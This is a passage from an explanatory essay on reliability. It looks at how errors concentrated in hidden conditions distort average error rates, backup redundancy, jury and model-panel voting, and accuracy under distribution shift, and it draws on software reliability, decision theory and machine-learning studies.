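If users could see the stakes before relying on the system, they could recognize the bad condition from the stakes and avoid it. The danger is greatest when the stakes become clear only later, for instance when a surgeon relies on a routine blood result from the week before. An evaluator can also miss the covariance by multiplying the error rate by the harm from a typical error, 2.98 in the example, when the harm from every error System B makes is 100.

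### When someone can choose the condition

Suppose a customs scanner misses 1% of the parcels containing contraband. If it is like System A, smugglers will lose 99% of their parcels however they wrap them. If it is like System B, and misses half of the parcels wrapped in one kind of foil, smugglers who learn this can use the foil to get half of their parcels through. The 1% average was accurate for the parcels scanned before, but it no longer holds once smugglers change how they wrap them.

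A condition hidden from everyone is much less useful to an opponent, so a user is most exposed when the other side knows more. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people are right to be wary of odds that someone else may know better or be able to influence, as when they buy a used car or bet on a horse. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they remark that few gambles come out of nowhere, and "the fact that they are offered tends to be bad news".

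The coin toss is again a mild example. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that a coin tossed by a typical person lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time, so a gambler who could see the starting side would gain about $19 on average from 1,000 bets of $1. One television contestant faced a toss that would either double a $5 million prize or eliminate them, and knowing the starting side would have been worth about $95,000. The team recommends concealing the starting side when the stakes are high. Choosing the starting side at random also works, provided nobody sees it before they call.

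An automatic search can have the same effect without an opponent. Suppose an engineer uses a program to propose designs for a metal bracket and a checker to test them, and that every design is too weak, so every pass is an error. The program proposes random designs until one passes, then proposes small variations on that design. With either system as the checker, the first pass comes after about 100 proposals on average. System A continues to pass 1% of the variations, so about 100 of 10,000 proposals pass. With System B, the variations stay in its bad condition and half of them pass, for a total of nearly 5,000. The search has increased the share of designs in that condition from 2% to almost all.

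### When nobody knows the mix

System B's error rate is 1% only if 2% of patients have high bilirubin. If a clinic knows only that the share is between zero and 10%, with 2% as its best guess, its best estimate of the error rate is still 1%, but the true rate could be anything from zero to 5%.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can express as a numerical probability, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a way to see the difference in people's choices. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but preferred the urn with the known ratio for either colour. No set of probabilities can explain this, because if red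 is more likely from the known urn than from the other, black must be less likely.

Knight thought that anyone forced to bet on the unknown urn would have to treat the two colours as equally likely. On that view the urns are equivalent, as System A and System B are for the single patient. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people still preferred the known urn after he explained that this conflicted with Leonard Savage's axioms. Savage, a statistician, was one of them when Ellsberg last asked him.

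Ellsberg called the missing quality of information "ambiguity" and suggested a rule for dealing with it. The rule takes a weighted average of two expected results: the one based on your best estimate of the probabilities, and the worst one you consider reasonable. The less you trust your estimate, the more weight the worst result should get. If the clinic gives the worst result three-quarters of the weight, System B scores ¼ × 1% + ¾ × 5% = 4%. System A scores 1% because its error rate doesn't depend on the mix, so the clinic would choose System A. But the clinic would also choose a test with a uniform error rate of 3.9% over System B, even though by its own best estimate that test would make almost four times as many errors.

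Ellsberg imagines a critic who complains that the rule counts bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The rule's defender replies that the estimate rests on very little, and says, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies". When the stakes are high, the defender prefers actions whose expected results don't depend much on which estimate is right.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such caution leads to odd behaviour once a decision has more than one stage. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. You may first pay $3 for a bet that pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow, and if not, you bet on black or red for a $10 prize.

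If you haven't paid, a plan to bet on black wins with a known chance of ⅓, while a plan to bet on red could win with any chance from zero to ⅔, so a cautious person plans to bet on black. If you have paid, you also win on yellow, so a plan to bet on red wins with a known chance of ⅔. The plan to bet on black now has the unknown chance, so the cautious person plans to bet on red. Someone who sticks to their plan will therefore choose a colour according to whether they have already spent $3, even though the money is gone and the choice of colour is the same either way. Someone who can't stick to a plan may do something worse and, despite worrying about hidden conditions, prefer not to receive information because they expect to change their mind when they get it.

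They also cite an experiment Yoram Halevy published in 2007, which suggests that some of the unease comes from a mistake in arithmetic. Halevy tested whether people value a two-stage lottery with known chances the same as the single-stage lottery they get by multiplying those chances. System B is such a lottery, with a 2% chance of the bad condition followed by a 50% chance of an error. Of the people who valued the two equally, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. The result is not conclusive, because economists such as Uzi Segal regard a dislike of two-stage lotteries as a preference rather than an error.

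Caution about an unknown mix has a better justification when one decision covers several uses. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, have a woman called Alice bet on the same colour in two draws, replacing the ball in between. Each correct draw wins $100. If Alice thinks every ratio in the unknown urn equally likely, her chances are as follows:

| Winnings | Known urn | Unknown urn |
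|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both urns pay $100 on average, but the unknown urn makes the best and worst outcomes more likely because both draws depend on the same ratio. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer the known urn, even if there is only a small chance of a second draw. But however much Alice dislikes risk, she should choose the unknown urn over a known one that has 42 or fewer balls of her colour.

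A clinic that will test thousands of patients from the same unknown mix is in Alice's position, so it has a reason to give up some expected accuracy for System A's predictability. A single patient with no opponent and no second test has no such reason, because choosing by the worst case would lower expected accuracy and the only benefit would be relief from not knowing the mix.

### What a single failure reveals

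System B has an advantage over System A because its errors give a laboratory a clue to their cause. System B errs only in the bad condition, so if the laboratory finds out that one of System B's results was wrong, it knows the sample came from that condition. It may not yet know that the condition is high bilirubin, but it can look for something unusual in the sample. An error by System A gives no such clue, because the sample is like any other.

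A correct result is less informative than an error. If each result has an independent 50% chance of error when bilirubin is high, one correct result lowers the chance that a patient has high bilirubin only from 2% to about 1%. Ten correct results for the same patient lower it to about 1 in 50,000.

Finding the condition can save a lot of money. Suppose each error costs £1,000, and a second method that is always right costs £50 per patient. Errors then cost an average of £10 per patient with either system, so using the second method for everyone isn't worthwhile. If the laboratory can recognise high bilirubin, it needs the second method for only 2% of System B's patients, which removes every error at an average cost of £1 per patient. A bilirubin measurement is therefore worth up to £9 per patient to a laboratory that uses System B, but nothing to one that uses System A.

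Software engineers rely on the same advantage when they repair faults. Littlewood and colleagues note that a successful repair usually corrects how the program handles many other demands as well as the one that failed, so the chance of failure falls by the total probability of all those demands. But some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on things that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. An unlucky repair can also make a program less reliable.

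Someone also has to notice the failure. If the laboratory never compares its results with another method's, System B can keep giving wrong results for half of the patients with high bilirubin, and nobody will have a reason to measure bilirubin.

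## Why do repeated uses and backup systems fail together?

A second method can miss System B's errors if high bilirubin disturbs both. So two systems with known average error rates may back each other up very well or hardly at all. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a formula that explains the difference.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee were writing about software. Some nuclear reactors have two separate channels that monitor for danger. Either can shut the reactor down, so the protection fails only if both fail when a shutdown is needed. If both run the same program, a fault in it can disable both at once. The owner might instead hire two teams to write separate programs for the same job, hoping the teams make different mistakes.

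Suppose a great many teams write the program without contacting each other. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that fail on it. Reliability engineers call θ the difficulty function.

Littlewood and colleagues set out the argument in steps. Choose one program at random, and one input at random from the operational profile. The chance of failure is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. Next, hold the input fixed at x and choose two programs. Because the teams worked separately, the failure of one program on x is no evidence about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Finally, let the input vary again. The chance that both programs fail is the average of these squares, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

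chance that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure rates. A variance is never negative, so the rate at which both programs fail together is at least this product, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

If every program is like System A, θ is 0.01 on every input and its variance is zero, so both programs fail together with probability 0.0001, or once in 10,000 uses. If every program is like System B, θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and zero on the rest. The average of θ² is then 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so both programs fail together once in 200 uses. Adding a backup cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100 for System A but only by half for System B.

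A majority vote among three programs is even less help to System B:

| Arrangement | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One program is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Two programs are both wrong | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Most of three programs are wrong | 0.03% | 1% |
| Most of 101 programs are wrong | nearly 0% | 1% |

In the bad condition, each System B program is no better than a coin toss, so a majority vote among an odd number of them is wrong half the time, however many there are.

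Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would give 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

These figures assume that teams work separately. Actual teams may share a misleading specification, so their programs can fail together more often than the formula predicts. Engineers also cannot look up the variance for a new project, because estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the reliability of a pair directly rather than infer it from the reliability of each program.

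### Systems with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages. Each way of working has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and

chance that both fail = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one kind of program tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a second blood test errs half the time for a different 2% of patients, those with a lot of fat in their blood, and never errs for anyone else. If no patient has both problems, the two tests never fail together, so the pair does better than a pair of System As.

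Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental programs and got one positive result and one negative, the latter from a rather contrived experiment. But the two difficulty functions are always likely to differ somewhat, so Littlewood and colleagues regard Eckhardt and Lee's result as the pessimistic extreme.

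If one system's difficulty function is constant, its covariance with any other system's is zero, so the two fail independently even without opposite weaknesses. Someone who owns System B can therefore add System A as a backup, and both will fail together only once in 10,000 uses, as often as two System As would.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues used this fact to study a reactor's two protection channels in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004). They divided the demands on the channels into fewer than 20 types. Engineers had estimated how often the hardware would fail on each type, but they had only an average failure rate for the software in one channel. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case by assigning the software's failures first to the type of demand on which the other channel's hardware was weakest, then to the next weakest,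 until the assigned failures accounted for the whole average.

Suppose the hardware behaves like System B and the software fails on 1% of demands overall. In the worst case, all the software failures fall on the 2% of demands where the hardware fails half the time. Both then fail on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of demands, fifty times the rate we get by multiplying their averages. This bound is useful because we can calculate it without knowing the software's hidden conditions, but it assumes that the hardware's failure rate is constant within each type of demand.

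A majority vote can even be less accurate when the tests have different weaknesses than when they share the same ones. Suppose three rare kinds of sample each make up 0.5% of the total. The first test always fails on kinds 1 and 2, the second on kinds 2 and 3, and the third on kinds 1 and 3. Each test errs on 1% of samples, but on every rare sample two of the three tests are wrong, so the majority errs on 1.5%. Three copies of any one test would err on only 1%.

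### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment they published in 1986. Programmers at universities in Virginia and California separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of another version they presumed correct.

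Knight and Leveson found that versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and decisively rejected the assumption of independence. Engineers, particularly in the United States, have often cited this result as a reason not to pay for several versions.

But Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable groups of three versions would have been if they decided by majority vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. That is a large gain, but modest compared with what independence could provide. If three programs each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, a majority vote among them would be over 300 times as reliable as one program alone. The groups also varied a lot, and some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

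Other controlled experiments gave similar results on average. Many of those with enough versions for statistical analysis used student programmers and small problems, so they are weak evidence about how much an industrial project would gain from extra versions. The experiments do show that separate versions do not always fail independently, and that extra versions can still help when some failures are shared.

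### Errors that come in runs

A single system can fail repeatedly for the same reason that two systems fail together. Suppose a hospital tests each patient 100 times during a long stay, and that a patient's bilirubin stays either high or normal throughout. Let n be the number of tests, ē the average error rate and V the variance of the conditional error rate across patients. If errors are independent once the condition is fixed, the number of errors per patient has variance

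nē(1 − ē) + n(n − 1)V

The first term is the variance that n unrelated tests would have. The second comes from the condition shared by every pair of tests on one patient, and it grows roughly with the square of n. V is zero for System A and 0.0049 for System B, the same variance that made two System Bs fail together.

| Over 100 tests per patient | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
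| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Patients with no errors | 37% | 98% |
| Patients with more than 30 errors | nearly 0% | 2% |

If each test came from a new, randomly chosen patient, the number of errors in 100 tests would follow the same distribution for both systems. The difference arises only because the condition persists when the same patient is tested again.

Persistent errors sometimes do less harm than scattered ones. If one wrong result is enough to ruin a patient's treatment, System B harms 2% of patients and System A harms 63%. System A is better when people can absorb a few errors but not many at once. For example, a furnace might tolerate isolated bad readings but overheat after ten in a row. The chance that any given ten readings in a row are all wrong is about 1 in 50,000 for System B, if the condition lasts throughout, and negligible for System A. Investors in mortgage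 securities, who could absorb a few defaults, faced this kind of harm when falling house prices caused many at once.

In software, the inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together. Peter Bishop presented evidence in 1993 that they form continuous regions. He pointed out that when a program's inputs change gradually, as in a temperature controller, they can enter a region only by crossing its edge, and they tend to stay inside for a while. The program may therefore run for a long time without failing and then fail many times in succession.

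Suppose a controller takes one reading a second and System B's bad condition lasts 100 seconds at a time. Because the condition is present 2% of the time, a bad spell starts every 5,000 seconds on average, and each spell contains about 50 errors. If spells start at random, an engineer who watches System B for 1,000 seconds has roughly a four in five chance of seeing no errors. System A would almost certainly make several in the same time.

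Retrying after a failure sometimes works. Paul Ammann and John Knight took versions from the 27-program experiment and, after a failure, ran them again on a slightly different input. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on how easily the small change escaped the range of inputs that triggered the fault.

Two copies of the same program can serve as backups for each other if they run under different conditions. In records from Tandem computers, where two copies ran on loosely synchronised machines, this setup tolerated 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only in particular operating system states, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once.

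### Why more readings may not help

Averaging could not correct the bathroom scale on carpet, and a formula shows how far it can help in general. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scatter between readings, and τ the standard deviation of an error that all the readings in a series share. The average of n readings then has variance

τ² + σ²/n

Taking more readings reduces only the second term. Suppose a chemist's balance has a scatter of 10 mg, and room temperature shifts all of a day's readings by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 mg. The average of 100 readings from one day has a standard deviation of 3.2 mg. With 10,000 readings, it is still 3.0 mg. Taking one reading on each of 100 days reduces it to about 1.0 mg, provided the temperature varies independently from day to day. Close agreement among one day's readings shows only that the scatter is small.

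A shared error matters less in a comparison. If the chemist weighs a filter before and after use on the same day, the shift affects both weights and drops out of the difference.

The same distinction arises when companies test a new version of a chatbot by having a language model grade its answers against the old version's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calls the case benign if the grading model is equally accurate on both versions. Its errors then rescale the measured difference. If its accuracy differs between the two versions, it can distort the comparison, and grading more answers will not remove the distortion. People would have to grade a sample of answers from both versions to estimate the distortion.

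### Juries with common evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet stated a theorem about group decisions. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 100,000 would be wrong about once in 8 billion decisions, according to figures in Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012).

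No real electorate is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the assumption of independence. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. They all read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, so most of them wrongly predict growth. A shared theory, or weather that gives them all headaches, could also make them err together. *Independent Opinions?* (2013) states more generally that opinions can be dependent even if people form them in isolation.

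The economists' forecasts become independent if we hold all their common causes fixed, just as two programs fail independently on a fixed input. But according to Dietrich and Spiekermann in *Jury Theorems*, this makes it harder to satisfy Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than wrong, because voters with misleading evidence are not. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video, most jurors will convict, and adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely. The jurors may be independent within this trial, but they may be competent only when we average over all trials, and then their votes may no longer be independent.

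Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the assumption of competence with a weaker one. A voter's chance of being right may fall below one half on some problems, but a chance of, say, 70% must be at least as common as a chance of 30%, and the same must hold for any two chances equally far above and below one half. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy usually approaches a limit below 100%. The limit is the share of problems on which each voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which the chances are exactly even. For voters like System B, it is 98% + 1% = 99%, which a single voter already achieves.

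The weaker assumption can also fail for systems that are very accurate on average. If System B instead errs 60% of the time in its bad condition, its average error rate is 1.2%. This violates the assumption because System B has a 40% chance of being right in that condition, and no other condition gives it a 60% chance. A vote among three such systems errs 1.3% of the time. The rate rises toward 2% as the panel grows, because a large panel's majority is almost always wrong in the bad condition and almost always right in the usual one.

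A large group can be almost certain to reach the right answer even when its members' votes are not independent. *Jury Theorems* describes a model by Philip Boland in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, Condorcet's conclusion that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right still holds as long as each voter copies the leader less than one-sixth of the time, because each voter is then more likely to be right than wrong even when the leader is wrong. A large group falls short of that certainty when there are problems on which its typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

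### Shared errors among language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, or let several models vote, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using data on more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

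Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since a question may have one tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and designs. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on a second model. A model that judged others also tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

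Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer ranked them at random. Many of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% doesn't measure error, but it shows how little applying to a second or third employer helps someone the models undervalue.

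Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

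The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Judges like System B have a correlation of 0.49, so a panel of them is worth at most about two independent judges, whatever its size. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variance and does not by itself give a majority's accuracy. Kohli also measured accuracy and found that the majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

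All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the other items.

Kohli chose to include many ambiguous items and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the judges failed together. On a different task with definite answers, nine judges were again worth only two independent ones. On the sentence items, how much people disagreed accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 14% when Kohli sorted the items more finely. The models mostly found items hard for different reasons than people did, so a person reading an item would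 have had little warning that the models might get it wrong.

Chen (2026) emphasises in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a panel fail together. Consider three systems that each err on 1% of inputs, with every pair failing together on 0.5%. All three might fail on the same 0.5% of inputs, and each might fail alone on a different 0.5%. Or each pair might fail on a separate 0.5%, so that all three never fail together. The correlations between pairs are identical in the two cases, but a perfect method of choosing among the three answers would be right on 99.5% of inputs in the first case and on all of them in the second.

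Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including the strongest available in mid-2026. Every model missed the same 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Chen attributes the difference to a small class of problems that every model gets wrong, which would be a harsher version of System B's bad condition. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. A faulty answer key, or a grading program that misread an answer's format, would also make it look as if every model had failed. Chen acknowledges that the grading is sensitive to how the program extracts answers.

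Multiple-choice tests can also hide questions that none of the models can answer. For each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option in a multiple-choice test. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will often guess correctly.

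Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They estimated the verdicts of 15 openly available models from five families using the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, at 0.26 on average compared with 0.36 within a family. But pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%, and under a second method of estimating verdicts they did so more often than pairs within a family.

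Part of the reason is that two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

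## Why does accuracy measured in tests fail to carry over to use?

Suppose a hospital tries System B's blood test on its general patients, 2% of whom have high bilirubin, and then introduces it in its liver clinic, where 20% do. The share of wrong results rises from 1% to 10%, although the test has not changed. With System A, the share would have stayed at 1%.

The product that does better in a trial on one mix of patients can even be the worse choice for another mix. A test that errs for 2% of every kind of patient would have twice System B's error rate among the general patients, but it is the better choice wherever more than 4% of patients have high bilirubin.

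### How far the error rate can move

Let w′ be the share of uses that fall in a condition after the mix changes. If the conditional error rates stay the same, the new average error rate is

w′₁e₁ + w′₂e₂ + … + w′ₙeₙ

Because the new shares also add up to 1, this average can't fall below the lowest conditional error rate or rise above the highest. Depending on the mix, it can take any value in between, so System B's average can be anywhere from zero to 50%.

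A small change in the mix of conditions can change the average error rate only slightly. If a share d of uses moves from some conditions to others, the average changes by at most d times the gap between the highest and lowest conditional error rates. In the liver clinic, the share of patients in the bad condition is 18 percentage points higher. The error rate in that condition is 50 points higher, so the average rises by 0.18 × 50 = 9 points.

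Another bound doesn't require knowing the conditional error rates. If no condition is more than k times as common in use as it was in the test, each term w′e is at most k times the old term we, so the average error rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. System B reaches this limit in the liver clinic, where high bilirubin and errors are both ten times as common as in the trial.

A hospital could apply this bound without knowing about bilirubin, but it would have to be confident that no kind of patient, including kinds nobody has thought of, had become more than ten times as common as in the test. The bound also gives no protection against a condition that never occurred in the test, because no finite k is large enough to cover it.

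This assumes that only the mix of conditions changes, but the error rate under each condition can change too, for instance when a developer updates a program. Zhao cites evidence that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved quite differently.

### Borrowers who change

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who won't. Its developers usually assume that future cases will come from the same population as the data they built and tested it on. The statistician David Hand suspected that this assumption is wrong more often than right. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) used the records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. About 9% of them turned out to be bad risks. A fixed rule built on data from just before this period became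 less accurate over the years. Hand attributes the decline to changes in the customers. The bank may have been lending to a different mix of people, or similar people may have behaved differently, and the overall error rate doesn't separate the two.

Hand also compared a simple linear formula with a more elaborate decision tree. The tree had lower losses at first, but its advantage had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to learn whether a customer repays, so it would have reached about that point before it had complete records on even the first 5,000 customers. It would therefore have adopted the tree too late to benefit from it. Hand thinks elaborate models are especially prone to this because they fit fine details of the data, which are less likely to persist than the broad pattern.

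Banks also distort their own test data, because they learn whether the applicants they accept repay, but not whether those they reject would have. If a rule turns away good customers, those errors never appear in the records.

Hand allows an exception when a rule uses every feature that helps to predict the outcome and combines them in the right mathematical form. Selecting cases by those features then doesn't spoil the rule. But this means having no hidden conditions, and Hand says it would take "a brave person" to be confident of that. Even then, the rule's average error rate could change, because some kinds of customer are harder to predict than others.

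The mix of easy and hard pictures also matters in image recognition. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each picture by how easily a trained model confuses its subject with something else. Error rates rise with the score, and new collections contain more high-scoring pictures than the original test set, which accounts for much of the models' drop in accuracy. Because the score comes from a model, this shows which pictures models tend to get wrong but not what makes those pictures difficult.

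### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers sometimes choose an unrepresentative mix of cases on purpose. In debug testing, as Zhao describes it, engineers concentrate on difficult or suspicious cases to find failures and repair their causes. In acceptance testing, they want to know how often the system will fail in a particular use, so each kind of case should count in proportion to how often it occurs in that use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor has the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

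The same program can do badly in debug testing and well in acceptance testing. A program's only defects might be a hundred of the "5,000-year" faults that Adams found in IBM's software, each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Debug testers who found them all would have a long and alarming list, but acceptance testers who ran the program as a typical customer would see a failure about once in 50 years. Zhao concludes that a program with many faults can be reliable and one with few can be unreliable.

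Zhao thinks most benchmarks for language models are closer to debug tests, because their makers pick hard questions to expose weaknesses. A model that scores 60% on one may therefore answer far more than 60% of everyday questions correctly.

One trial can serve both purposes if the testers know how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose a laboratory runs System B on 500 samples with high bilirubin and 500 without, and finds 250 errors, all in the first group. The raw error rate is 25%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of samples in use gives an error rate of 1% for the general patients and 10% for the liver clinic. The laboratory can do the same for any other mix of patients, but only because it recorded bilirubin.

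### Cues that work only in the test

A machine-learning model's errors come to depend on hidden conditions during training, when the model learns to use whatever helps predict the answers in its examples, including cues unrelated to the task. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a model that has seen few cows on beaches and labels one an orca because of the background.

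A model that relied entirely on the background would be an extreme version of System B. It would misidentify every animal photographed outside its usual surroundings and no others, so its error rate would equal the share of such photos. If that share was 1% in the test, the model would score 99%. On a collection where half the cows were on beaches and half the orcas were on grass, it would score 50%.

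Choosing the model with the best test score doesn't rule out reliance on cues that are missing in use, and may favour it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show. If so, the most accurate possible model on those photographs has to use the ink. But when a clinic uses the model to help make the diagnosis, doctors may not have marked the lesion yet.

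Models can also come to rely on a misleading cue they don't need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found this in simple classifiers trained on easy tasks they could have solved without the cue. One reason is that a cue that fits most training examples gains influence early in training, and further training removes that influence only slowly.

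### Subgroups without labels

A label such as "collapsed lung" covers patients who differ in medically important ways. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for such subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. They examined a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition.

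They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had drains. With those shares, the two subgroups should average 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the three figures may not come from exactly the same comparison, but the gap between the subgroups is large either way. The model also does worse on the patients who are in more danger, because those with drains are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. This is the same covariance between error rate and loss that made System B so harmful when its bad condition coincided with high stakes.

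Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder case in a model for detecting hip fractures, which had an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures and about a third of those the model missed, though the second figure is rough because the test included only 38 subtle fractures. Some gaps do little harm. A model for X-rays of limbs did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on other abnormalities, but the team considers this unlikely to matter because the disease is rarely urgent.

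Hospitals can check for such gaps by reporting accuracy separately for each sex, age group or scanner. But this standard approach misses failures caused by image properties that aren't in clinical records, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the categories developers have recorded.

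### Equally accurate models that diverge

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way often fail in different places, so a misleading cue isn't the whole explanation. They call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the usual test.

A standard epidemic model illustrates how accuracy on existing data can fail to carry over to forecasts. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate this difference from the data but not β or D separately. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. That fits β = 0.2 with D = 10, and equally β = 0.6 with D = 2. About 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in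 the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. Because both fit the early data equally well, a forecaster can't choose between them by measuring accuracy on that data.

Something similar happens with neural networks, the layered programs behind most image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 of them on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

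The team repeated the experiment with medical models. Ten versions of a program that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence for skin conditions was weaker. Ten versions of another program seemed to vary more on one skin type than chance would explain, but the differences on three others could easily have been luck.

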